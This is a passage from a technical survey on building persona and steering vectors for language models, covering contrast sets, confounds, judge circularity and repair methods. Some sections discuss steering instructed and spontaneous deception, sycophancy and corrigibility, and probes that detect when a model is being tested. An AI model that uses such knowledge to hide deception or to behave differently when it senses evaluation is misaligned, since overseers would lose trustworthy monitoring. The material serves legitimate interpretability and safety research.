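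If the two moves lay along one line, the choice of negative prompt would affect only the vector's length. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found signs that they don't. They built an altruism vector for Qwen2.5-7B by contrasting altruistic answers with non-altruistic ones, then had the model play economic games. In the Dictator Game, where one player decides how much of $100 to give away, the model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at a strength of 3. Steering the other way had weak effects, and beyond a strength of −2 the model began to offer more money, not less. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not share an axis. (Very strong steering also made the model less coherent, so the increase at the negative end may partly reflect damage.)

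A developer might want a model to write with more feeling, whether happy or sad, rather than push it toward one of the two. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) reports that the usual vector for sentiment, positive minus negative, had a win ratio of 0.64 on positive prompts but only 0.16 on negative ones. The researchers instead average the positive and negative poles and subtract neutral text.

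When an effect could come from either side of a contrast, the solution is to test both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared how human users responded to a sycophantic AI and a neutral one, because affirming users and challenging them might each have effects. Two of its studies added an AI that challenged users. A developer can likewise build one vector against neutral answers and another against frank disagreement, then compare the two.

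The contrast also matters for research on *concept injection*, in which researchers add a vector for a word such as "trumpets" to a model's activations and ask whether the model notices an unusual thought. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector is the activation for a prompt about the word minus the average over prompts about other words. With $X$ as the set of other words,

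$$v_{c,X} = h_c - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{w\in X} h_w .$$

The set varies across studies. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses 100 common nouns, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses 99 words and a different prompt, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a large English vocabulary. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) uses 50 words for simple concepts and, for complex ones, sentences about a contrasting concept.

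Replacing the set $X$ with another set $Y$ changes the vector by $\bar h_X - \bar h_Y$, the difference between the two sets' averages. This difference doesn't depend on the concept $c$, so every concept's vector shifts by the same amount. The shift would be small if $X$ and $Y$ were large random samples from one vocabulary, because their averages would be nearly equal. But if one set contains only concrete nouns and the other is a whole vocabulary, their averages may differ systematically, and adding more words of the same kinds wouldn't remove that difference.

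A shared shift can't by itself explain why a model names the right concept, but it could affect how often the model detects anything. A common control replaces the concept vector with random noise of the same length. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), noise raised the probability of answering "yes" by 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 for real concept vectors. That rules out the possibility that any vector of that length would have the same effect. It doesn't rule out an effect of the contrast set, because the noise isn't built from one. To test for that effect, researchers would have to rebuild the vectors with a different set of words and see whether the model's reports change.

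### Situations and performances

A trait can appear in the examples only if the questions elicit it. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed sycophantically in 93% of cases when the prompt was casual, 5% when it was neutral and 2% when it addressed the model as an expert. Neutral questions alone would have produced very few examples of sycophancy. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports the same problem in measurement. Many behaviours never appear on neutral text, so the researchers had to supply contexts that elicit them.

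A vector built from one kind of situation may also work poorly in another. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing styles from short general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. They then used the vectors to steer two models as they wrote summaries and emails. Writing in the second person and organising text under headers transferred poorly in both models, while the tweet style became much stronger. The judge and its scale changed with the task, so some of the difference may come from the scoring.

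Even in a suitable situation, a model told to show a trait may play a caricature of it, and the prompts often encourage this. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' evil character has a "chillingly clear intent" and finds deep satisfaction in the pain he orchestrates. *Steering at the Source* defines evil entities as opposing humanity in all their actions. An engineer who hides a safety defect to protect a bonus matches neither description, though many people would call the act evil. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) uses long lists of adjectives as prompts, with "extremely" before each adjective.

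Exaggerated examples may even make a vector look better. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct deceives when instructed to and when unprompted. The two kinds of deception had much in common inside the model, but steering worked unevenly between them. The researchers suggest that instructed deception is more "explicit and loud" in the model's activations, so directions taken from it have more dramatic effects. If so, a strong steering effect is partly a sign of exaggerated examples.

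### One trait from three kinds of text

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested how much the form of the examples matters, using the trait "evil" in OLMo-3. They elicited the trait in three ways. For descriptions, they introduced an evil character and asked the model to continue a hypothetical situation. For dialogues, they stopped the text just before the character's next turn. For narration, they asked for a story and gave sample stories to establish the tone. They built one vector from each kind of text and a fourth from all three combined, then tested every vector on every kind. Without steering, the model's evil score was between 1.3 and 1.9 out of 100. The table gives the average rise with steering.

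| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |
| All three | +9.0 | +20.1 | +8.3 |

Every rise was statistically significant except the dialogue vector's on narration (p = 0.064). The effects varied greatly from answer to answer, with standard deviations of 18 to 35 points. The vectors therefore transfer across forms, and the narration vector raised scores on the dialogue tests more than the dialogue vector did.

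Yet the three vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities below 0.5. Swapping the judge had made a far smaller difference. The steered answers also differed in content. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted them by four motives from a psychological theory of evil: harm as a means to an end, wounded pride, idealism and sadism. Harm as a means to an end was the most common motive with every vector. The description vector produced more wounded pride, while the dialogue vector produced more idealism and very little sadism.

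In a second model, Apertus-8B, the similarities were again below 0.5, but on each kind of test, the vector built from the same kind of text had the largest effect. The dialogue vector brought out more sadism in this model, so examples of the same form don't produce the same version of evil in every model.

The dialogues and sample stories differed in writer as well as form. GPT-5.1 helped write the dialogues, while an uncensored Llama model drafted the stories because leading models routinely refused. Some of the disagreement between vectors may therefore come from the writers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues varied the form for only one trait, so the full comparison that Campbell and Fiske require isn't possible here.

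### Equal scores from unequal vectors

Feng and colleagues varied which language model wrote the contrasting prompts. They used four models, built vectors from each model's prompts and applied them to Llama-3-8B. Each of five personality dimensions received two ratings from 1 to 5, one for each pole. The benchmark score is the sum of the two ratings, averaged across the five dimensions.

| Model that wrote the prompts | Benchmark score (out of 10) |
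|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1B-Instruct | 8.93 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the choice of writer. The spread in scores between writers is only 0.67 points, but that is more than half the gap between the best score and the 8.39 reached by a prompt containing a single adjective.

More importantly, the comparison covers scores, not vectors. Feng and colleagues describe a "self-interested" character as competitive, sceptical and direct, someone who puts personal goals first. One writer might fill its examples with greedy people and another with sceptics. A judge could rate both equally low in agreeableness, even though the two vectors would make a model behave differently. *Gotta Catch them all* warns that two models with the same sycophancy score may fail for different reasons,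 one seeking approval and the other avoiding conflict. The "evil" vectors are a real case of different directions producing similar scores. To show that two writers produced the same concept, a researcher would have to compare the vectors' directions and the kinds of behaviour they cause.

### When an instruction changes nothing

Instructions don't affect every answer. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of telling a model to play someone who is afraid of snakes. The instruction matters if the next question is about the model's greatest fear, but perhaps not if it is about the colour of the sky. The usual procedure treats both answers as full examples of the fear.

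A simple model shows the cost. Suppose every instructed answer shifts the activations by $r$, the effect of being told to play a part, and only a share $q$ of the questions adds the shift $t$ that belongs to the trait. The mean difference is then

$$v = r + q\,t .$$

If the trait appears in 40% of the answers, its part of the vector shrinks to 40% of its full size, while the role-playing part, $r$, stays the same. Steering 2.5 times as hard restores the trait but also multiplies $r$ by 2.5.

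Davarmanesh and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing labels with *soft labels*, which measure how much attention the model pays to the instruction. For a prompt $p$ with an instruction in front, the label at layer $\ell$ is

$$y_p^{(\ell)} = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{instruction}} A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p),$$

where $A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p)$ is the attention that a chosen token $t$ near the end of the prompt pays to token $j$ of the instruction. Prompts without an instruction get a label of 0. A regression model then learns to predict the labels from the activations, and the concept's direction comes from the fitted model. The question about the sky would get a low label and have little influence.

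The method was tested on 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas. With a fixed token and ordinary labels, it steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 49.3% of them. Choosing the token by its attention to the instruction raised this to 78.2%, and adding soft labels raised it above 90%. However, attention is only a proxy for the concept. A model that takes "honest" to mean "blunt" can attend closely to the instruction and still act on the wrong reading, and soft labels would then give the mistaken examples more weight.

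### What the judge recognises

The persona-vector procedure filters out unaffected answers, which creates a selection effect. If 60 of 100 sycophantic answers openly flatter the user and score 85, while the other 40 leave a false belief uncorrected and score 35, a cut-off of 50 keeps only the flattering answers. The vector then represents open flattery, even if the description covered more than that.

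Filters tend to favour strong displays of a trait. *The Assistant Axis* kept a trait only if enough of its prompt pairs produced scores at least 50 points apart. In *PsyPlay* (2025), a study of role-playing models, attempts to show a trait "a bit" succeeded less often than attempts to show it "very" or "extremely" strongly. The rubric in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) also favours strong displays, since its top grade is "dramatic" and depends on how densely markers of the trait appear in a text. Subtle examples are the most likely to fall below a cut-off, though they may be closest to how the trait appears in ordinary use.

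Developers often evaluate the vector with the same judge that filtered the examples. Subbiah and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to filter the examples, tune the steering strength and score how well each style came through on the original kind of question, and they call the result a best case.

The problem is worse when a model generates the prompts, the questions and the rubric from the same description, because any misreading then affects both the vector and the judge. If the generating model interprets "honest" as "blunt", the filter keeps blunt answers and a blunter model scores as more honest. The score could be just as high if the generating model interpreted "honest" as "accurate". The score measures how well the vector matches the generating model's interpretation, but no step checks that interpretation against the description.

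Adding more judges doesn't test whether a rubric describes the trait if they all use that rubric. When Feng and colleagues had models from three companies score the same answers, the scores agreed closely. Three human experts also rated 200 answers, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with GPT-4.1-mini's. Because everyone used the same rubric, this agreement is good evidence only that a language model can apply a rubric as people do.

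A measure that doesn't rely on the judge model can reveal the error. Sun and Zhang also built a vector for forgiveness, which they described as giving second chances and being willing to restore trust. As they steered harder, the judge rated the model as more forgiving in every game, but in several games, including one that began with a betrayal of trust, the model's choices became less forgiving. It talked about rebuilding confidence and sent the other player smaller sums as a cautious first step. Sun and Zhang noticed the mismatch only because the games also recorded dollar amounts. They acknowledge that using one model to rate both the examples and the games could make the evaluation circular.

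### Checking the reading itself

The easiest remedy is to write a description that rules out wrong readings. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) describes sincerity as unwillingness to manipulate others' impressions for personal gain, and adds that it is not bluntness, moral superiority or poor tact. A similar line in a description of "honest" would exclude the blunt example set.

Adding clauses to a description doesn't make its vague terms precise, so cases help too. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes supplementing written principles for AI models with human decisions about varied cases. For a steering vector, the developer could mark a few dozen borderline answers as honest or not before any model writes a rubric. If the rubric gives different results from the developer's marks, the model has misread the description, and the developer learns this before building anything.

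Evaluation items should come from people who did not help build the vector. One source could be the facets in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, which come from dictionaries and earlier research. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used an existing benchmark, MASK, which separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Three methods of steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty raised the share of honest answers from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest on known facts and facts supplied in the prompt and smaller on questions about statistics, a difference that a single score from a home-made rubric would have hidden.

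A developer can also have a second writer, preferably a person or a model from another company, expand the same description without seeing the first version. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models differ in how they interpret written rules by default, so a second model may well expose a choice that the first writer made without stating it. The developer then builds a vector from each version and scores both with both rubrics. If each vector does well only on its own rubric, the description has at least two readings, and the developer has to decide which one was meant.

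## What besides the trait gets into the direction?

The mean difference includes confounds as well as the trait, even when the example texts show exactly what the developer described. It contains every feature whose average differs between the two sets of texts, in proportion to that difference.

### What averaging keeps

Suppose an activation is a sum of features. Feature $k$ has a direction $f_k$ of length 1, and text $i$ contains an amount $x_{ik}$ of it. Let $b$ stand for whatever all the texts share and $e_i$ for random variation:

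$$a_i = b + \sum_k x_{ik}\, f_k + e_i .$$

Averaging over each set and subtracting gives

$$v = \sum_k \Delta_k\, f_k + (\bar e^{+} - \bar e^{-}), \qquad \Delta_k = \bar x_k^{+} - \bar x_k^{-}.$$

The shared part $b$ cancels, and so does any feature that is equally common in both sets, however strongly it shows in each text. Every other feature stays, weighted by $\Delta_k$. The trait description doesn't appear in the formula, so the trait is weighted by the same rule as any other feature.

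If sycophantic answers exceed candid ones by 0.6 in sycophancy, 0.6 in answer length and 0.4 in enthusiasm, and the three directions are perpendicular, then without random variation the sycophancy vector has length $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.94$. Its cosine with the trait direction is $0.6/0.94 = 0.64$. Squaring the cosine gives the trait's share of the vector's squared length, which is 41%. Answer length and enthusiasm make up the other 59%.

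| Invented example set | Trait | Length | Enthusiasm | Cosine with trait | Trait's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 41% |
| Length balanced | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.83 | 69% |
| Length and enthusiasm balanced | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Trait exaggerated | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.86 | 73% |

Exaggerating the trait may be easier than balancing the data, but it works only if the confounds stay the same size. If enthusiasm doubled along with sycophancy, the trait's share in the last row would be 59%.

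Changing the steering strength scales the confounds along with the trait. A developer who used a negative strength to reduce sycophancy would also get shorter, flatter answers.

The arithmetic is an idealisation, because real features may overlap and their effects may not simply add up. Even so, vectors do pick up unintended content. Opiełka and colleagues found that a function vector for "antonym" can also carry the language of its examples, such as French. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a vector meant to improve logical inference may encode little more than a preference for one answer label.

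### Why more examples don't help

As with concept activation vectors, more examples shrink only the random part of the vector. If each set contains $n$ independent texts, and the activations within each set have a total variance of $\sigma^2$ across all dimensions, the random part has an expected squared length of $2\sigma^2/n$. Suppose $\sigma^2 = 10$ in the example above. With 100 texts per set, noise raises the vector's expected squared length from 0.88 to 1.08, and the trait's share is 33%. With 1,000 texts per set, the squared length is only 0.90 and the share rises to 40%. More texts cannot raise the share above 41%, because new sycophantic answers written in the same way will also be too long.

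The same pattern appears in real vectors. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour. They presented every dataset in seven ways, using different combinations of an instruction, five worked examples and an answer already filled in. With 200 to 500 examples presented in one way, resampling hardly changed the vector (the cosine was above 0.99). But vectors built from the same questions presented in different ways had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86.

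Some of that disagreement comes from where Braun and colleagues read the activations. They read them at the answer if it was already filled in, and otherwise just before the model answered, when its computation is different. But the three presentations without a filled-in answer also disagreed with each other, with cosine similarities of 0.32 to 0.44. The instruction and the worked examples probably add features of their own to the direction. All seven presentations steered about equally well on average, so here again different vectors had similar scores.

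### Shortcuts in earlier models

Researchers found this problem in text classifiers before they found it in steering. In one standard task, a model is given two sentences and must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) explain in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that words such as "not" can be more common in the contradictory pairs, so a model can score well by detecting negation.

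In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues named such clues *annotation artifacts*, because people leave them in examples they are asked to write. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues described models that gave right answers for the wrong reasons, for example by judging that one sentence follows from another whenever the two share their words. A year later, Geirhos and colleagues used the term *shortcut learning* for the general pattern, in which a network learns a rule that works on its usual test data but fails when conditions change. Persona vectors are open to the same problem, because their examples are also written on request, in this case by a language model.

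Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can use a correlated feature even when the concept's own features allow perfect accuracy. Their result applies to a probe trained to maximise its margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples. The probe uses the correlated feature when it helps to separate the examples nearest the boundary, because doing so widens the margin. A mean difference includes a correlated feature whenever the feature's average differs between the two sets of examples, even if it wouldn't widen the margin.

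### Inputs that move the wrong way

A confounded vector can look effective on average and still fail on many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat with 40 multiple-choice datasets. For each question, they measured how quickly the model's preference for the answer showing the trait rose as steering strength increased. In several datasets, steering lowered this preference on almost half of the questions.

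The format of the answers explained part of this variation. Tan and colleagues had shuffled the options so that "A" and "B" marked the trait-showing answer equally often. Steering still worked better when that answer was B in a dataset about accepting changes to one's goals, and when it was A in one about a model's awareness of being a language model. Models were also generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No". These biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets and little in others.

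A bias of this kind can reverse the effect of steering on some questions. If steering raises the preference for the trait-showing answer by 0.5 and also raises the preference for B by 0.8, regardless of B's content, the total effect is +1.3 when B shows the trait and −0.3 when A does. When each case makes up half of the questions, the average is still 0.5, so the vector seems to work even though it lowers the preference for the trait-showing answer on half of them.

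Shuffling should have removed the letters from the mean difference, but some bias remained, so balancing the data doesn't guarantee an unbiased effect. The additive formula doesn't explain this bias. The trait's direction may overlap with a direction that favours B, or later layers may respond to the same push differently depending on the letter. Tan and colleagues warn that there may be other biases of this kind, and much of the variation in many datasets remains unexplained.

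Tan and colleagues conclude that steering success depends mostly on the dataset and not on the model, because datasets that steered well in Llama tended to steer well in Qwen (a rank correlation of 0.77). Each dataset covered a different behaviour, though, so the correlation doesn't show whether a dataset steered poorly because its examples were poor or because its behaviour is hard to steer.

Braun and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the training activations. In their tests, about a third of all samples moved the wrong way, with a range from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs pointed in similar directions. It was also more reliable when the two sets overlapped less along the steering vector, which they measured with a discriminability index,

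$$d' = \frac{|m^{+} - m^{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}},$$

where $m^{\pm}$ and $s_\pm^2$ are the means and variances of the two sets along that line. In the datasets that were hardest to steer, the two sets overlapped heavily.

These measures can reveal inconsistency in a dataset, but not an error that all the pairs share. If every sycophantic answer is 50 words longer than its candid partner, the pairs will agree closely and the sets will separate well, partly because of length. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) gives a more detailed diagnosis by taking the differences produced by 5 prompt pairs on 100 questions and splitting their variation into a part due to the prompts and a part due to the questions. A large question effect means that no single vector suits every context. But a confound that appears with every prompt and question doesn't vary, so it would remain in the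 average unnoticed.

### Matching and crossing the examples

The most direct fix is to build pairs of texts that differ only in the trait. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) had a language model choose 100 subjects for each concept and put them into a fixed template, giving pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". The great advantage of matching is that whatever the two sentences share cancels out, even if nobody has thought of it. The persona-vector procedure already matches the questions, and *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) does the same when its data allow.

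Matching the two texts in a pair can't remove a feature that comes with the trait. Two answers to the same question share a topic, but the sycophantic one may still be longer. A developer also can't turn a candid answer into a sycophantic one by changing one adjective. A pair simple enough to match perfectly may contain little of the concept. For example, "A chef is happy" mentions happiness but doesn't show how a happy chef talks.

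When a developer can name a confound, *counterfactual examples* can break its link with the trait. These are texts that have the trait without the confound or the confound without the trait. For length, the developer would need long and short sycophantic answers and long and short candid ones. Writing $T$ for texts with the trait and $0$ for texts without it, the vector is then

$$v = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_{T,\text{long}} - \mu_{0,\text{long}}) + (\mu_{T,\text{short}} - \mu_{0,\text{short}})\big].$$

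Each bracket compares texts of similar length. The four groups don't need equal numbers of texts, because the developer averages within each group first.

The best evidence for crossing trait and confound in this way comes from probes, not steering vectors. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined whether probes can detect when someone is testing a model. Earlier probes had learned to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, but benchmark questions usually have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, and user requests usually don't. Devbunova had a language model rewrite user requests in benchmark format and used the opening lines of a dialogue benchmark as casual test questions. The table shows how often each probe, reading Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, classified a prompt as a test.

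| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual test questions | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and user requests, but the usual probe still learned their format, which was the more important confound.

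The improvement after crossing is large, but it doesn't prove that the new probe detects testing in general. Its casual test questions all came from one dialogue benchmark, in both training and evaluation, so the probe could have learned to recognise that source. It also classified every prompt from two safety benchmarks as an ordinary request. Crossing removes the confound the developer named, but the texts that fill the new groups can introduce another. Each additional two-way confound also doubles the number of groups to fill, so a trait with three confounds needs 16.

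Banning certain words is a simpler way to remove a named confound from the texts. In the emotion study by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. According to *World Properties without World Models* (2026), the instructions forbade the emotion's name and its synonyms, so that the vectors would represent the emotion and not the word. The ban doesn't cover the other words that usually appear near them, so a story about desperation can avoid "desperate" and still mention an arrest, a lost job and a broken marriage.

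*World Properties without World Models* tested this using stories written under such a ban. Averaged word embeddings, which ignore word order and context, identified the right emotion out of 12 for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8.3% for guessing. The ban therefore doesn't show that a vector represents more than vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues offer better evidence that it does, from another test that kept the wording almost fixed. When they changed only the dose in a sentence about taking a painkiller, the emotion vectors' readings changed with the danger.

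### Projecting out a known direction

A developer can also repair the vector and leave the texts alone. If $u$ is a direction of length 1 for a confound such as answer length, the developer can subtract the part of the vector that lies along it:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u)\,u .$$

In the three-feature example, projecting out length raises the trait's share from 41% to 69%, the same as balancing length does. To do this, the developer has to identify the confound and find its direction, which may also be contaminated.

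Sofroniew and colleagues used a version that doesn't require a list of confounds. They noticed that features unrelated to emotion sometimes affected their vectors' readings, so they recorded activations on emotionally neutral text, found the directions along which these varied most, and projected out enough of them to cover half the variance. This reduced fluctuations from one token to the next, though their main findings held without it. They think some confounds from the stories probably remain. The method can remove only features that vary in neutral text, so if the model sets most of its sad stories in hospitals, a "hospital" feature could survive.

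Another drawback of projection is that it removes any part of the trait that lies along the confound. Suppose the trait direction $t$ has a cosine of 0.5 with the confound direction $u$, and the vector is $v = 0.6\,t + 0.4\,u$, whose cosine with $t$ is 0.92. Projecting out $u$ leaves $0.6\,(t - 0.5\,u)$, whose cosine with $t$ is only 0.87. Balancing the data would have worked better, because it removes the $0.4\,u$ and leaves $0.6\,t$ intact.

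The risk of including other concepts is greater when the direction comes from a probe. Suppose gender and profession are correlated in a dataset, and a developer wants to remove gender from a classifier's activations. The gender probe is likely to use some features of profession, so projecting out its direction also damages the information about profession. Kumar and colleagues studied a method that repeats this step with a new probe each time. The more strongly the two concepts were correlated, the more useful information the method destroyed, until the classifier could only guess. In some cases, even the first step made a fair profession classifier start to depend on gender.

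### Contrastive covariance steering

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) introduces contrastive covariance steering, which uses other concepts to find confounds that nobody has named. The method starts from texts labelled by concept. A topic or style that varies within many concepts is probably not specific to any one of them, so the method suppresses it.

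Let $\mu_c$ be the average activation for concept $c$ and $\mu_G$ the average of all the concept averages. For each concept, the matrix $S_c$ records how far its texts lie from this common centre in every direction:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c} (h_i - \mu_G)(h_i - \mu_G)^{\top}.$$

For a target concept $t$ and a set $N$ of other concepts, the method computes

$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|N|}\sum_{c\in N} S_c, \qquad v_t = W W^{\top}(\mu_t - \mu_G).$$

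The columns of $W$ are the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $A_t$. These are the directions along which the target's texts lie far from the centre and the other concepts' texts don't. Multiplying by $WW^{\top}$ keeps only the part of the target's displacement that lies along these directions. The weight $r$ sets how strictly the method penalises directions that other concepts also use.

In the invented example, suppose the average squared distance from the centre along sycophancy is 0.5 for the target and 0.1 for the other concepts. Along length, the values are 0.5 and 0.6, and along enthusiasm, 0.3 and 0.05. With $r = 1$, the differences are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.25. Keeping the two leading directions ($k = 2$) removes length but not enthusiasm, so the trait's share is again 69%.

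Xenos and colleagues tested the method by deliberately adding a confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and built example sets in which about 90% of the texts came from one group of topics. Their score ranged from 0 to 2 and combined the concept's presence, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Without the projection, the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted topic, and its score fell to 0.306, from 0.565 with balanced topics. With the projection, the cosine was 0.071 and the score was 0.543. Removing the topic directly, using topic labels, gave a score of 0.583. The method therefore achieved about 86% of the improvement from direct removal without using those labels.

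The method also outperformed six other steering methods on each of four benchmarks in three models. On AxBench, 23 human raters ranked the methods they compared in the same order as the LLM judge. Instructing the model in the prompt still worked better than any steering method on AxBench. The planted-topic test is more relevant here, because a better score alone doesn't show that a vector has fewer confounds.

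The choice of other concepts determines which confounds the method can find. If length varies in their texts, the method can suppress it without anyone naming it. If only the sycophantic texts are enthusiastic, the method treats enthusiasm as part of sycophancy and keeps it. If the other concepts include warmth and politeness, the method may suppress features that sycophancy properly shares with them. In a separate test, 5 to 10 other concepts gave most of the benefit, and performance peaked at 20 and was lower at 50. Xenos and colleagues associate large pools with noise and with concepts related to the target.

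### Denoising with a sparse autoencoder

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, work with the features that an SAE has learned. They score each feature by how well it separates the two sets of texts:

$$s = \frac{|\bar a^{+} - \bar a^{-}|}{\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2}.$$

Here $\bar a^{\pm}$ are the feature's average values in the two sets and $\sigma_\pm^2$ are its variances. The method multiplies the highest-scoring features by a factor of 10 to 100, reconstructs the activations and computes the concept vector from them. This reduces the influence of randomly varying features on the vector.

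With the mean difference, the method improved steering of Llama-3.1-8B on all six concepts tested. Steering's effect, measured as the increase in the share of outputs showing the desired behaviour, rose from 18% to 24% for sycophancy, from 20% to 36% for political speech, and from 28% to 30% for corrigibility. Zhao and colleagues describe the gains as 4% to 16%, although the gain for corrigibility was only 2 points. With 50 prompts per concept, 2 points is one output and 6 points is three. The team also tried up to seven feature counts and five scaling factors, so some of the smaller gains may be luck.

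The score is higher for features that reliably separate the sets, and a consistent confound separates them very well. Suppose sycophancy and length both differ by 0.6 between the sets, but the variance within each set is 0.3 for sycophancy and 0.1 for length. Sycophancy then scores 1 and length scores 3. If the method selected only length and multiplied it by 10, the trait's share of the vector would fall from 41% to about 1%. SAE features rarely correspond so neatly to one property, but the example shows that this form of denoising can strengthen the part of the mean difference that comes from biased examples, even as it addresses the random part.

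Zhao and colleagues also tried amplifying the features that the method had not selected, and steering usually got worse. This suggests the selected features matter for steering. A developer would still have to inspect them to find out whether they represent the trait, and could then remove any identified as confounds.

### When the confound belongs to the trait

Every repair depends on the unwanted feature being separable from the trait. Length probably is, since answers of any length can be sycophantic or frank. Enthusiasm is harder to separate. A developer can ask for sycophantic answers in a flat tone, but these may show a different kind of sycophancy, closer to quiet deference than to gushing praise. Balancing enthusiasm would then leave out much of the sycophancy that users encounter. As with warmth, whether this counts as a loss depends on the trait description.

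*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) shows that removing a shared direction from a vector can discard most of it. The study built vectors for four emotions in a speech model and found that a single shared direction accounted for 61% to 64% of their combined squared length. At one layer, three of the four vectors had cosines of 0.89 to 0.94 with this direction, so removing it discards 79% to 88% of each one's squared length. The removal changed the cosine between the "angry" and "happy" vectors from 0.69 to −0.56, which means they went from being similar to pointing in partly opposite directions. Even after the removal, steering didn't fully separate the emotions.

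The shared direction may include features of emotional speech in general, such as energy or expressiveness. These features don't distinguish anger from happiness, but an angry voice may no longer sound angry without them. The study also rescaled every vector to length 1 before steering, which enlarged what remained of those three vectors, including any noise, by a factor of roughly 2.2 to 2.9. Keeping part of the shared direction is a possible compromise, and the study tried several fractions. How much to keep depends on whether the developer wants speech that sounds angry or only speech that sounds more angry than happy.

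## Does the direction that detects a trait also produce it?

Developers use persona vectors both to steer a model and, as probes, to monitor it, but the same vector may not do both well. A vector that detects a trait accurately can have only a weak effect when used for steering, and in some parts of a model it can even suppress the trait.

One reason is that models often have to represent a concept without acting on it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give the example of a model that refuses a harmful request. It has to recognise the harm without writing anything harmful itself. Another reason is geometric and would apply even if the two sets of example texts differed only in the trait.

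### Filters and patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the geometric problem in brain recordings. It distinguishes a *filter*, the weights that combine many measurements into one score for a signal, from a *pattern*, which shows how much each measurement changes when the signal changes. A computer interface for a paralysed patient needs a good filter, because only the accuracy of the score matters. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, because a filter can give a large weight to a place unrelated to the function in question.

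In their simplest example, one sensor picks up the signal $s$ plus a heartbeat $d$, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d .$$

Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best filter is $(1, -1)$. The pattern is $(1, 0)$, because the signal reaches only the first sensor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same example and warns that common methods for explaining machine-learning models have this problem too.

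Now suppose that the first number in an activation records sycophancy plus answer length, and the second records only length. The filter $(1, -1)$ detects sycophancy perfectly because it subtracts the length. If a developer adds this filter to the activation, the first number rises by 1 and the second falls by 1. The model's later layers then receive the same numbers as they would from an answer with two more units of sycophancy and one fewer unit of length, so the $-1$ that made the detector accurate may also make the answer shorter. Adding $(1, 0)$ instead would change only the sycophancy.

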